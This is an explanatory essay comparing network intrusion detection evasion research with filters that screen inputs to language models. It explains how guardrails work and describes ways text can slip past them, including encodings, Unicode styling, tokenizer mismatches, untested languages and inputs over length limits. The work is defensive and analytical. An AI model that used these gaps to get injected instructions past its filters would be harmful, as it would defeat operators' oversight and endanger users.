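# What network intrusion detection evasion research teaches about filtering the inputs of language models

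## How network intrusion detection and language model filtering work

A network intrusion detection system (NIDS) is a program that inspects copies of the traffic on a computer network and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Companies have sold such systems since the 1990s. An input filter, or guardrail, similarly inspects text before a language model acts on it, and passes, flags or blocks the text. Such filters now protect chatbots and agents, which are language models that can take actions such as sending email or running code.

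Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, got attacks past all four of the popular commercial network intrusion detection systems they tested, and researchers have kept finding and closing gaps since. How useful this research is to someone who filters text for a language model depends on how similarly the two kinds of system work.

### Watching a network

Data crosses a network in packets. When a browser asks a web server for a page, the request passes down through four layers on the sending computer, and each layer adds its own information. The application layer produces the request in a protocol such as HTTP. The transport layer adds port numbers, which identify the program at each end. The network layer adds the addresses of the two computers, and the hardware layer sends the result over a cable or by radio. The packet has headers, which hold addresses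 and other details, and a payload, which holds the application's data. This description follows the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which Scarfone and Mell (2007) wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Most applications that need reliable delivery use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). TCP numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can put them in order and the sender can resend any that are lost. The receiving application gets a TCP stream, which is one continuous sequence of bytes, however the data was split into packets. This matters for detection because a string that identifies an attack may begin in one packet and end in the next.

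A network-based intrusion detection system monitors traffic, while a host-based system runs on the computer it protects and monitors its logs, running programs and file changes. Ptacek and Newsham explain that a host-based system can get exact information from the operating system about what is happening on the machine, but misses low-level network events. They note that a network-based system can connect attacks on many machines at once, but has to predict what each machine will do with the packets it receives. Scarfone and Mell advise most organisations to run both.

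The classic NIDS is passive. Its network card runs in "promiscuous mode", so it accepts every packet regardless of the address. The packets come from a tap on the cable or from a spanning port, a socket on a network switch that outputs copies of everything passing through. Because the original traffic never goes through the sensor, the sensor is unobtrusive but cannot reliably stop anything. A busy switch may also fail to copy all the traffic.

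Traffic has to pass through an inline sensor, as it does through a firewall, so the sensor can block it. A system that tries to stop attacks as well as report them is an intrusion prevention system (IPS). Much of the software can do either detection or prevention, and administrators can usually turn the prevention features off. Besides blocking traffic, an IPS may cut a connection, reconfigure a firewall, or change the content, for instance by removing an infected attachment from an email and delivering the rest.

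Moving the sensor into the path changes how it inspects traffic. *IPS Concept*, in the documentation for the open-source system Suricata, describes the difference between its passive and inline modes. As a passive monitor, Suricata waits until the receiver has acknowledged TCP data before inspecting it. Inline, it inspects new data immediately, together with earlier data where possible, in a window that slides along the stream. Inline, it can also block traffic, which a passive monitor cannot do, and it does so by default when it hits a parsing error or runs out of some resource, so that an attacker cannot get past the rules by causing the error.

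Network intrusion detection systems process traffic in much the same order. Suricata's *Packet Pipeline* lists capture, decoding, stream handling and detection; the manual for Snort, another open-source system, lists decoding, preprocessing, detection and logging.

Suppose someone looks up the Sunday opening hours on a public library's website, and the browser's request is long enough to need two packets. A switch forwards both to the web server and sends copies to a passive sensor. The sensor decodes each packet separately, reading the hardware, network and transport headers, noting the addresses and ports, and checking each header for anomalies. Next, preprocessing uses what the sensor has stored about the connection to put the two pieces in order, join them and recover the HTTP request. It then normalises the request, which means rewriting it into one standard form.

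Snort then looks for attacks in two stages to save time. Most of its rules contain a characteristic string, and Snort first searches for the strings of a whole group of rules in parallel. If the address of the opening-hours page happens to contain one of them, Snort evaluates the full rule, finds that another condition fails, and neither raises an alarm nor logs anything. The library's server doesn't wait for these checks, so it has probably already sent the page.

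The rules in this example are signatures, patterns that each correspond to a known threat. In most 1998 systems, a signature was little more than a substring search. Ptacek and Newsham give the example of a monitor that searches for "phf", the name of a program that attackers were exploiting on web servers. Signatures work well on known attacks but poorly on variants. In Scarfone and Mell's example, a signature that searches for the malicious file "freepics.exe" fails if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe".

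Most products combine the first method with two others, anomaly-based detection and stateful protocol analysis. Anomaly-based detection builds a profile of normal activity over days or weeks and reports large departures from it. If web traffic usually takes up 13% of a network's capacity in working hours, a much higher share raises an alert. This method can catch new attacks, but it tends to produce many false positives, which are alarms about harmless activity. Stateful protocol analysis follows each session and compares it with a model of how the protocol should work. For example, a user who has not yet logged in to a file server should issue only a few commands. Vendors build these models mainly from published standards, but must also allow for the many products that depart from the standards or fill gaps in them.

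All of the methods make errors. Settings that let fewer attacks through generally raise more false alarms, and many organisations accept the extra work of sorting through them.

### What reaches a language model

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens and gives each one a number. A token is a short unit such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one or a punctuation mark. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, based on everything in its context window, which is the stretch of tokens it can take into account at once.

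In most applications that window holds a good deal more than the user's message. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a study that classifies the ways of constructing prompt injections, write the context as

C = ⟨s, u, d⟩

where s is the system prompt, the standing instructions from the developer; u is the user's message; and d is a set of data segments, such as retrieved documents, web pages, the results of tools and stored memories. The model should follow s and u, and treat d as material to work on. But all of it arrives as tokens, and any sequence of tokens in the window can in principle influence what the model does next.

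Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text. In indirect injection, a third party puts it in an email, web page or document that the system later processes. Usage is not settled. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes the attack as a third party misleading the model, which excludes direct injection.

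A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap and are often confused, but Damianakis and Psounis offer a usable distinction. A jailbreak attacks the model's safety training, while an injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user. Getting a translation tool to write computer code is an injection, even if the code is harmless. Persuading a model with no system prompt to produce forbidden content is a jailbreak rather than an injection, because there was no instruction to override.

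Many filters also depend on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the program that computes it (an encoder) places texts of similar meaning close together. A common measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and near 0 when they have little in common. What counts as similar depends on the encoder. An ordinary sentence encoder captures a text's topic and what it asks for, as Damianakis and Psounis point out, and that need not coincide with the technique an attack uses. Two attacks built on the same trick but about different subjects may lie far apart.

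### Where filters sit and how they decide

A developer can place a filter at four points: the user's message, a retrieved document, a tool's result, and the model's output. A filter on the user's message alone doesn't check text that comes in through a document. An output check is not an input filter, but the same software often does both. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) notes that Llama Guard, Meta's safeguard model, checks both sides of a conversation. In an agent, the output of one step is also often the input of the next.

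The simplest filters use string rules. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes one for chatbots that retrieve documents before they answer. Its rules, which the paper calls "signatures", are regular expressions (patterns that describe sets of strings) or combinations of keywords that occur near each other. The filter first normalises the text. It then flags the text but lets it through, replaces the offending part with a neutral placeholder, or blocks the whole input, depending on the confidence level of the match.

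*Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) gives an idea of the size of such a rule set. The filter it audits works on text passing between models and outside tools, and has 93 regular expressions in seven categories. Of these, 41 concern direct or indirect injection and 16 concern jailbreaks; the rest cover such things as leaked prompts and stolen data. The filter decodes common encodings, makes four versions of each input and tests every pattern on all four. Another 50 terms feed a risk score r between 0 and 100, and a separate step assigns the input an injection mode m, which may be "none". The decision comes down to one line:

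flag the input if m ≠ none, or if r > 50.

Filters of another kind compare the input with stored attacks by way of embeddings. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) sets out the procedure. The operator collects known attacks a₁, a₂, and so on, computes an embedding e(aᵢ) for each and keeps them in a database. A new input x goes through the same encoder, and the filter flags it if

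maxᵢ cos(e(x), e(aᵢ)) > τ,

where τ is a threshold that the operator sets according to how many false alarms are tolerable. Adding a new attack to the database requires no retraining. The database can start small: the builders of *SHIELD* (2026), a defence against prompts that waste a model's computing resources, began with 15 examples for each type of attack. Rebuff, an open-source prototype, can add to its own store. It hides a marker, a "canary token", in the prompt, and if the marker leaks, Rebuff can save the embedding of the input that came with it.

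A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to score how likely a text is to be an attack. It is usually much smaller than the model it guards. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, for example, comes in versions with 22 million and 86 million parameters. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), classifiers are better than string rules at catching attacks in new wording, but they flag a substantial share of legitimate questions about prompt injection itself. A security student's question about how these attacks work could easily be flagged.

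The last option is to use a second language model to judge whether the text contains an attack. Rebuff has a layer of this kind, and *SHIELD* uses gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. Judges are slow compared with other filters, and the survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) describes several attempts to cut the delay with smaller models. Judges and classifiers can overlap, since Llama Guard is a language model used as a classifier. Even a capable judge does not catch everything. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* gives the example of a command to prune a database that is dangerous only because the backup is not in order. A guardrail trained to detect harmful conversation may not flag it.

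Tools often mix these approaches. NOVA, another open-source project, lets an analyst combine keywords, a similarity threshold and a question for a language model in a single rule. Its syntax follows YARA, a language malware analysts use to write signatures.

The four methods of filtering language model inputs only partly match the three methods of network detection. String rules are signatures applied to text instead of network traffic, and stored embeddings resemble signatures that allow inexact matches. Classifiers correspond less closely to network anomaly detectors, which learn what normal activity looks like, because an injection classifier typically learns from examples of both attacks and harmless text. None of the four corresponds to stateful protocol analysis.

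Suppose the library's visitor puts the same question to a chatbot on the website, and the library runs all four kinds of filter. The application passes the question about Sunday hours to the string rules, which normalise it and find no match. The encoder computes the question's embedding, whose similarity to the nearest stored attack is, say, 0.2, below the threshold of 0.8. The classifier returns a score close to zero, and the judge labels the text harmless. The application then retrieves the library's page of opening hours. In a careful design, that page also goes through the filters before it joins the system prompt and the question in the context window. The model writes its answer and an output filter checks it. The visitor then learns that the library opens at noon, though all of these checks make the wait longer.

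### Who has drawn the analogy

Truesdell (2025), in *To See AI Security's Future, Look to Network Security's Past*, makes the comparison most directly. The article likens the text of a prompt to the payload of a packet, and describes a "prompt guard" as a modern form of intrusion detection or prevention system. The guard intercepts text at the programming interfaces that connect the parts of an application, rather than on network cables. Truesdell argues that choosing the point of interception well matters as much as choosing where to put a firewall, and that different points may call for different rules, just as network engineers use different signatures for incoming and outgoing traffic. The article is a blog post from a vendor, the security company Pangea, and contains no measurements, so it is good evidence that practitioners think in these terms but does little to show that the old remedies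 will work.

In the Help Net Security interview *Why security teams cannot rely solely on AI guardrails*, Peter Garraghan, who heads the AI security company Mindgard, similarly likens guardrails to a web application firewall, a filter that inspects the requests sent to a website. Garraghan warns that hardly anyone in security would be comfortable with such a firewall as their critical defence, and that guardrails deserve the same caution.

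The vocabulary has spread well beyond these two. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* uses the term "LLM firewalls", and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses "AI firewalling" for an intermediary that sorts an agent's inputs into attacks and ordinary text. But OpenAI reports that such systems do not usually catch fully developed attacks, which have come to resemble attempts to manipulate a person more than suspicious strings inserted into text. Detecting these attacks is about as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI prefers to compare an agent to a customer service worker whose powers the employer limits because some callers will try to deceive them.

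The two systems differ in three ways that affect any analogy between them. Network protocols have written specifications, but natural language does not. A network monitor usually receives a copy of the traffic, while input to a language model usually passes through the filter before reaching the model. Finally, a prompt carries instructions and data in the same channel.

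## When the filter and the system behind it read an input differently

A network monitor has to predict how another computer will treat each packet. In January 1998 two papers showed that it often can't, because the traffic doesn't contain enough information.

Ptacek and Newsham pointed out that the monitor and the server usually run different software and may sit at different points on the network. A packet that passes the monitor may never reach the server, or the server may discard it, perhaps because its software applies a rule that the monitor's lacks or because the server has run out of memory. The monitor's copy of the packet is the same whether the server accepts the packet, discards it or never receives it.

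Paxson (1998) described the same weakness from the point of view of someone building a monitor, in the *Subterfuge attacks* section of the paper that introduced the monitoring system Bro. A subterfuge attack uses traffic that the monitor interprets one way and the receiving computer another. Paxson considered such attacks particularly hard to defend against, partly because a successful one leaves no trace, whereas an operator can at least find out that a monitor has crashed. In the revised version of *Bro* (1999), Paxson called Ptacek and Newsham's paper the more thorough of the two and adopted its terms, insertion and evasion.

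### Insertion and evasion

Insertion happens when the monitor accepts a packet that the end system rejects. Ptacek and Newsham show how this can defeat the search for "phf". The attacker sends the request in small pieces and mixes in packets with extra letters, built so that the server will discard them and the monitor will not. The extra packets put "leasedontdetectt" after the p, "is" after the h and "orme" after the f. The two machines then hold different requests:

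- the server has "GET /cgi-bin/phf?"
- the monitor has "GET /cgi-bin/pleasedontdetectthisforme?"

(The paper prints the longer string with one t too many.) The letters p, h and f still appear in order but are no longer adjacent, so the search fails.

Evasion, in the narrow sense used in 1998, is the opposite mistake, in which the end system accepts a packet that the monitor rejects. The attacker puts the parts of the request that would reveal the attack into such packets. In the paper's example, the monitor is left with "GET /gin/f", which matches no signature, while the server again receives the whole request. People also use "evasion" more broadly for any way of escaping detection, which includes insertion.

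Ptacek and Newsham found openings for insertion more often than any other weakness in the products they tested. But they thought evasion in the narrow sense was easier to exploit and did more damage, since an attacker can carry out a whole session in packets that the monitor ignores. They also conceded that attackers can rarely add or remove letters as freely as in the example. In practice, attackers tend to exploit the mismatch earlier, while the monitor is still putting the stream together. For instance, a few extra packets can make it lose track of the sequence numbers, so that it discards the genuine data that follows.

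The obvious cure for insertion is a stricter monitor, which rejects anything doubtful. A little notation shows why this isn't enough. Let M be the set of packets that the monitor accepts and E the set that the end system accepts. Then

insertion uses packets in M but not in E;

evasion uses packets in E but not in M.

A stricter monitor accepts fewer packets. This leaves fewer packets for insertion, but an attacker can use any packet that the monitor newly rejects and the end system still accepts for evasion. A more lenient monitor has the opposite effect. Ruling out both attacks requires the monitor to accept exactly the same packets as the end system. One monitor usually watches many machines that each accept a different set of packets, so no single level of strictness suits all of them.

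A monitor and the server it protects may differ in how they handle data in a SYN packet, the packet that opens a TCP connection. Such packets normally carry no data, but the TCP standard requires a computer to accept any they do carry. The rule is obscure, and some software may get it wrong. A monitor that ignores the data will miss an attack on a server that follows the standard, while a monitor that reads the data is open to insertion when the server discards it.

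### Bugs and ambiguities

Many mismatches are bugs in the monitor. For example, a checksum is a number that the sender computes from a packet's contents so that the receiver can detect damage, and nearly every receiver discards a packet whose checksum is wrong. If a monitor doesn't verify checksums, an attacker can insert data by sending packets with bad ones. The remedy is to verify them, which Paxson notes a monitor needs to do anyway because packets are fairly often damaged by accident in transit.

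Ptacek and Newsham looked for candidates for insertion by reading the source code of FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, and noting each point where it discards an incoming packet. They listed 11 in the main routine for the Internet Protocol (IP), 12 in the code for IP's optional fields and 31 in the main TCP routine. A monitor that behaves differently at any of these points may have a gap there.

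Other mismatches are ambiguities, which better programming alone can't remove. Ptacek and Newsham call a problem ambiguous if the monitor cannot reach an important conclusion about a packet without a second source of information. They list nine, without claiming that the list is complete:

| What the packet leaves open | What the monitor would need to know |
|---|---|
| Whether its time to live is long enough for it to arrive | Layout of the network |
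| Whether it is too large for a later link | Layout of the network |
| Whether the destination refuses packets whose sender prescribed the route | Configuration of the destination |
| How long the destination keeps incomplete sets of fragments | Operating system of the destination |
| How the destination resolves overlapping fragments | Operating system of the destination |
| Whether the destination accepts packets with certain TCP options | Operating system of the destination |
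| Whether the destination drops packets with old timestamps | Operating system of the destination |
| How the destination resolves conflicting TCP segments | Operating system of the destination |
| Whether the destination checks the sequence number of a reset message | Operating system of the destination |

The time to live is a number in a packet's header that each router reduces by one. When it reaches zero, the router drops the packet. In Paxson's example, the monitor is 10 hops from the attacker and the server is 18. The attacker first sends the text "USER" with a time to live of 20, and both machines receive it. The attacker then sends "nice" with a time to live of 12, so it passes the monitor but expires before it reaches the server. Finally, the attacker sends "root", numbered to occupy the same place in the stream as "nice", with a time to live high enough to reach the server. The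 server receives "USER root", while the monitor has seen both "nice" and "root" as possible second words.

In this case, a monitor with a map of the network could work out from the header which version the server read. But the attacker has many other ways of getting the server to drop one version, and Paxson concludes that the monitor cannot reliably determine which one was accepted. Waiting for the server's reply doesn't help either, because a TCP acknowledgement gives only the number of the next byte the server is due to receive, which is the same for "nice" and "root".

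A monitor can at least detect the conflict, because a properly working sender always resends the same data. Bro therefore reported an event whenever a repeated packet differed from the original. Faulty software also causes such differences, so some of these reports were false positives. Paxson also suggested that a monitor could follow both readings at once and check each for attacks.

An administrator could look up most of the missing knowledge in the table and give it to the monitor. Later researchers tried this, as well as devices that rewrite ambiguous traffic. But the monitor cannot easily learn the rest, such as that a server just ran out of memory and dropped a packet.

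### The tests of 1998

Ptacek and Newsham tested four products: RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and Network Flight Recorder (NFR). NFR was, strictly speaking, a monitoring engine that customers could use to build an intrusion detection system.

They ran up to 27 tests on each product, all imitating the same attack. A script sent the phf request to a target computer, and only how the packets carried the request changed between tests. They chose this attack because all four products detected it in its ordinary form and it was easy to reproduce.

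The target ran FreeBSD and served as the control. In almost all the tests, a small program on it printed whatever text came through, so the authors could see whether a real computer had received the request. The monitor should have raised an alarm if the request had arrived and stayed silent otherwise. An alarm was the correct result in 20 of the tests and silence in seven. Whenever a product failed to report an attack, the authors restarted it and repeated the test several times. They also reran a baseline test to make sure the product was still working.

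One baseline test sent the request in a single packet, and the other sent it one character at a time. All four products passed both. Seven other tests used IP fragmentation, in which the sender or a router breaks a packet into smaller ones and the receiver reassembles them. No product detected the attack in any fragmentation test that the authors ran on it, even though two of these tests just sent each fragment once and in the right order. The authors confirmed separately that NFR's code could reassemble fragments, but its string matching did not work on a TCP stream that had arrived in them.

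The products differed more on malformed packets. Four of the tests show the effects of strictness:

| How the packets carried the request | Correct result | RealSecure | NetRanger | SessionWall-3 | NFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With wrong IP checksums | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| With wrong TCP checksums | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
| Without the acknowledgement flag | No alarm | Alarm | Not tested | No alarm | Alarm |
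| Inside the SYN packet | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

Any alarm in the top three rows is false, because the target discarded the packets and no attack took place. RealSecure and NFR raised one every time, so an attacker could have used such packets to insert text into the stream they reconstructed. SessionWall-3, the strictest of the four, correctly raised no alarm in all three cases, but it missed the request in the SYN packet, which RealSecure and NFR caught.

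A monitor can pass both kinds of test. One that verified checksums and also read the data in SYN packets would have passed all four of these tests with this target. But it is difficult to make a monitor strict at exactly the points where the end system is strict. Ptacek and Newsham suspected that SessionWall-3 had another weakness of this kind, because it stopped recording a connection as soon as it detected a reset message. An attacker might be able to stop the recording by sending a reset that the server ignores.

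Ptacek and Newsham warn against treating the number of failed tests as a measure of a product's quality. They are surely right, because one missing ability, such as matching strings in fragmented traffic, makes a product fail seven tests. NetRanger's results are also incomplete. The researchers couldn't obtain their own copy, so they tested it over the internet at an organisation that already used it, and they didn't run seven of the 27 tests.

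The paper's table and text disagree about some of the TCP tests, which is another reason for caution. According to the table, RealSecure detected the attack when the sender duplicated a TCP segment, but according to the text, it never detected an attack in such a test. They agree on fragmentation, checksums and SYN packets.

Ptacek and Newsham thought many of the faults were minor and easy to fix, and some were so basic that they doubted the vendors had tested their products in any depth. They worried more about the ambiguities, several of which had no obvious solution as long as the monitor relied on the traffic alone.

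### The same gap in front of a language model

An input filter also has to predict how another system will read its input. It classifies a text based on its own reading, but the harm depends on how the language model reads it. In *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six protection systems, including products from Microsoft and Meta, and reported evasion in the wide sense at rates of up to 100%.

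In *Broken-Token*, a paper on defences, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) observe that guardrails often fail to interpret text disguised with a cipher or an encoding, while the model behind them can still follow it. They suggest that one possible reason is that the filter and the model learned from different data. This is close to evasion in the narrow sense, because the end system, here the model, can interpret text that the filter can't.

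#### Tokenizers and Unicode

The filter and the system behind it may have different tokenizers, and so split the same input into different tokens before either interprets it. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) compares the tokenizers of two models that developers use as safety classifiers, DeBERTa and Llama Guard. On 100 random sequences of DeBERTa tokens, Llama Guard's tokenizer produced 1.73 times as many tokens on average, so a sequence of 20 became about 35. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary prose, since random sequences are an extreme case.

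Attacks tuned against one of the classifiers tended not to work on the other. The paper suggests that the mismatch between tokenizers could be the reason, though it does not test this. If so, a second filter with a different tokenizer might catch some of what the first one misses.

How much does the tokenizer affect what a model understands? Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026), in *TokSuite*, trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers. The models had the same architecture, the same initial values, the same mix of training data in five languages and the same number of training steps. The researchers then asked them easy multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is. Native speakers rewrote the questions in ways that real users might, with typing errors, missing accents or decorative characters. The measure was the relative loss of accuracy,

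(A₀ − A₁) / A₀,

where A₀ is a model's accuracy on the original questions and A₁ its accuracy on the altered ones.

The average loss over all kinds of change was 0.24, and it ranged from 0.17 for the best tokenizer to 0.27 for the worst. Unicode styling caused the largest loss, an average of 0.53 of the models' accuracy. Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to every character, and it includes ornamental versions of ordinary letters, such as letters in circles, which people read without trouble. Thirteen of the 14 models lost between 0.51 and 0.61. The model that used the tokenizer from XGLM, a multilingual model from Meta, lost only 0.11 because that tokenizer first converts ornamental characters to plain ones. This conversion also means that the model can't represent the original characters faithfully.

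A filter and a model with these two kinds of tokenizer would probably read styled text quite differently. If only the filter converted the characters, it might flag an instruction that the model could hardly read, much as RealSecure raised alarms about packets that the target had discarded. The filter might also miss an instruction that the model could read well, if only the model converted the characters.

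A larger filter might not help much with this. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models of 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters with the same tokenizer, and the average losses were 0.26, 0.26 and 0.22. However, these models were answering quiz questions, not acting as filters, and recognising an attack is a different task. The experiment shows that the choice of tokenizer changes how well a model reads unusual text, but it doesn't measure how often guardrails miss attacks.

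Zychlinski and Kainan detect disguised text by measuring its characters per token. Tokenizers break unfamiliar strings into short pieces, so disguised text has fewer characters per token than ordinary text. In one of their examples, the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o splits a 613-character passage into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. It splits a disguised version of the same length into 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. Their filter flags any text below a threshold, which is 2.92 for this tokenizer.

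The method separated ordinary from disguised text with 99.7% to 99.9% accuracy, depending on the tokenizer, on about 20,000 English prompts and 100,000 disguised versions of them. The filter works without interpreting the text's meaning. Similarly, Ptacek and Newsham pointed out that a network monitor could still report abnormal packets when it couldn't reconstruct their contents, although an alarm that gives no information about the attack is much less useful to an administrator.

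#### Languages

Counting characters per token works badly outside English. Ordinary Chinese and Arabic text also has few characters per token, and the method became much worse at telling it from disguised text. Zychlinski and Kainan propose adding a second tokenizer, trained on English, to detect whether a text uses another script.

Filters can also be worse at a language than the models they guard. In June 2025, Google announced that it had tested the filters of Model Armor, its commercial filtering service, in nine languages, and that results might vary in quality in other languages (Google Cloud, *Model Armor release notes*, 2025). A developer who puts such a filter in front of a model that is fluent in an untested language does not know how far the filter lags behind the model there.

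Small errors seem to widen gaps of this kind. Altıntaş and colleagues found that typing errors and similar noise made models lose 21% of their accuracy in languages other than English, compared with 15% in English. One cause is that a misplaced space or letter can break a familiar word into meaningless fragments. After a spacing error in the Turkish for "day count", two of the tokenizers split the phrase differently, and neither split matched its word boundaries.

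#### Length and file formats

A filter may also have a shorter context window than the model. Meta's original Prompt Guard reads 512 tokens at a time, and Meta recommends that developers split longer prompts and scan the pieces in parallel. If they don't, the model may act on text that the filter never processed.

Google has raised its own limit several times. Model Armor's filter for prompt injections and jailbreaks handled 2,000 tokens in May 2025 and 10,000 from that July. In August 2026 the limit rose to 65,536 tokens, or about 262,000 characters, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* (2026).

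How a filter handles texts above its length limit seems to deserve as much attention as the limit itself. An older version of Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* warned that detection became less accurate for texts that were too long, but that the service returned no error. An application could thus receive a clean result for a text that the filter had not handled properly. According to Google Cloud's documentation, the service now returns "NO_MATCH_FOUND" for a text within the limit in which it detects no attack, and "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" for a longer one. Longer texts still go unchecked, but the application can now tell and decide whether to let them through.

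Model Armor can extract and screen the text of common office documents, but it skips files larger than 4 megabytes. It also checks only the first 256 web addresses it finds. A model that accepts larger files, or reads parts of a document that the filter's extraction leaves out, can therefore read text that the filter did not screen.

#### Bugs in language model filters

Some mismatches are as mundane as an unchecked checksum. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes one in a medical text classifier that works the same way as some guardrails. If someone loads the model from a folder that lacks the tokenizer's files, the software creates a vocabulary of five tokens without raising an error, and every word becomes "unknown". The classifier still gives answers, but they reflect only how common each category was in its training data.

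The classifier's output alone does not reveal the fault. When the developers test the model, they now measure the vocabulary size and the share of unknown tokens, and the test fails with a clear error if either is wrong. Anyone who runs a trained filter could easily do the same.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The developer of a language model application can give the filter exactly the text that the model will receive. The operator of a passive network monitor lacks this advantage, because the monitor may see packets that a router later drops or whose time to live runs out before they reach their destination. The developer can also find out which tokenizer the model uses, how long its context window is and how the application extracts text from files, and choose or configure the filter to match.

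So most of the differences described above are more like bugs than like the nine ambiguities. Removing them may take a lot of work, and is sometimes impractical. A vendor that sells one filter for many models has much the same problem as a monitor that watches many machines, since a filter that matches one model's tokenizer will not match another's. But the information needed to remove the differences exists, and a developer who controls both the filter and the model can usually get it.

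Even when the filter and the model process exactly the same tokens, they can interpret them differently. Identical tokens mean that M = E in the notation used for packets, which rules out the narrow kinds of insertion and evasion. On a network, this would be enough for the phf signature to work, because the monitor and the server would have the same string. But a small classifier may pass a paragraph that a larger model treats as an instruction, or flag one that the larger model would have treated as a quotation.

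There is also no reference implementation for a filter to copy. Ptacek and Newsham could list the points at which FreeBSD discards a packet, but nobody can draw up such a list for a language model. Its response to a text depends on billions of numbers set in training, and no line of code determines which instructions it will follow. Developers have to find that out by testing, which covers only the inputs they try.

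A server either accepts a packet or rejects it, whereas a language model may follow an embedded instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. A filter's classification can also be uncertain. The classifier in *KinyaMed* assigned a probability of only 0.55 to its most critical category, so small changes to the input could change the result. Changes in capitalization did affect it, but the developers could not tell whether this was because of the low probability or because the tokenizer produced different tokens.

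The filter and the model behind it also change, so a comparison of how they read inputs may be out of date within months. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* (2026) lists filter updates in June, July and September of that year, and developers replace the models too.

The closest thing to a reference implementation is the guarded model itself. A developer could use a second copy of it as the filter, so that both have the same tokenizer, context window and command of languages. This would be slow and expensive, but it would remove many of the mismatches. However, the copy would probably share the model's weaknesses, so a text that can mislead the model might also mislead the filter.

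## Attacks split across packets, messages and documents

Even a filter that interprets text exactly as the guarded model does can miss an attack if it reads only one piece at a time. For example, a network monitor might search each packet separately for "phf". If one packet ends in "p" and the next begins with "hf", neither contains the string, so the monitor raises no alarm. The server then joins the pieces and receives the whole request.

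### Fragments, segments and overlaps

Networks split data at two layers, IP and TCP. An IP fragment's header gives its offset, or position in the original packet, and shows whether more fragments follow. A TCP segment, a piece of the stream, carries a sequence number. The receiver uses the offsets and sequence numbers to put the pieces in order.

A monitor has to do the same, and Ptacek and Newsham list several ways to get it wrong. Fragments usually arrive in order, so a programmer may assume that they always do. A monitor may also start reassembling when the final fragment arrives, even if others are still missing. Some monitors of the time ignored TCP's sequence numbers and joined segments in order of arrival, which fails even on innocent traffic because a change of route can reorder segments. A monitor can also miss a segment permanently, because the sender retransmits only what the server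 failed to receive.

Pieces can also overlap. Suppose a server is waiting for the first three bytes of a stream. A segment with bytes 2 and 3 arrives early, followed by one with bytes 1 and 2, and they disagree about byte 2:

| | Byte 1 | Byte 2 | Byte 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment that arrives first | | x | f |
| Segment that arrives second | p | h | |
| Result if the receiver keeps the old data | p | x | f |
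| Result if the receiver keeps the new data | p | h | f |

If the monitor keeps the old data and the server keeps the new, the monitor records "pxf" and misses the attack. Ptacek and Newsham found that the operating systems of 1998 did not agree on a policy:

| Operating system | Overlapping IP fragments | Overlapping TCP segments |
|---|---|---|
| Windows NT 4.0 | Always old data | Always old data |
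| Solaris 2.6 | Always old data | New data in a forward overlap |
| Linux | New data in a forward overlap | New data in a forward overlap |
| HP-UX 9.01 | New data in a forward overlap | New data in a forward overlap |
| Irix 5.3 | New data in a forward overlap | New data in a forward overlap |
| 4.4BSD | New data in a forward overlap | Not listed |
| FreeBSD 2.2 | Not listed | New data in a forward overlap |
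| AIX 3.25 | Not listed | New data in a forward overlap |

In a forward overlap, as in the example, the new piece starts before the stored piece and runs into it. Windows NT would therefore have ended up with "pxf" and Linux with "phf". A monitor with a single policy would have reconstructed the wrong string for one of them, and Solaris required a different policy at each layer. Researchers were still testing for such differences in 2025.

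A monitor with no record of each server's operating system could follow every possible reading at once, as Paxson suggested, but Handley, Paxson and Kreibich show in *Network Intrusion Detection* that there are soon too many readings to manage. An attacker who sends two versions of each of n bytes creates 2ⁿ readings. In their four-byte example, the text could be "root", "nice", "rice" or any of 13 other strings.

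### What a monitor has to remember

To reassemble anything, a monitor has to store pieces until the missing ones arrive, and both the monitor and the server eventually discard incomplete sets. If the monitor discards a set of fragments sooner than the server does, the server may complete a packet that the monitor no longer can, which is evasion in the narrow sense. If the monitor waits longer, it may complete a packet that the server has dropped, which is insertion. The monitor's time-out therefore has to match the server's, which depends on the server's operating system.

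TCP connections are harder because they can stay open indefinitely without any traffic, and a monitor can't keep a record of every silent connection forever. Ptacek and Newsham describe an attack in which the attacker waits between packets until the monitor has dropped its record of the connection. The attack is called "Sneakers", after a film in which Robert Redford gets past an alarm system in a similar way.

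Keeping a connection's record for too long also causes problems. After the connection closes, the same two computers can open another with the same addresses and port numbers but new sequence numbers. A monitor that still holds the old record may discard the new data as out of sequence.

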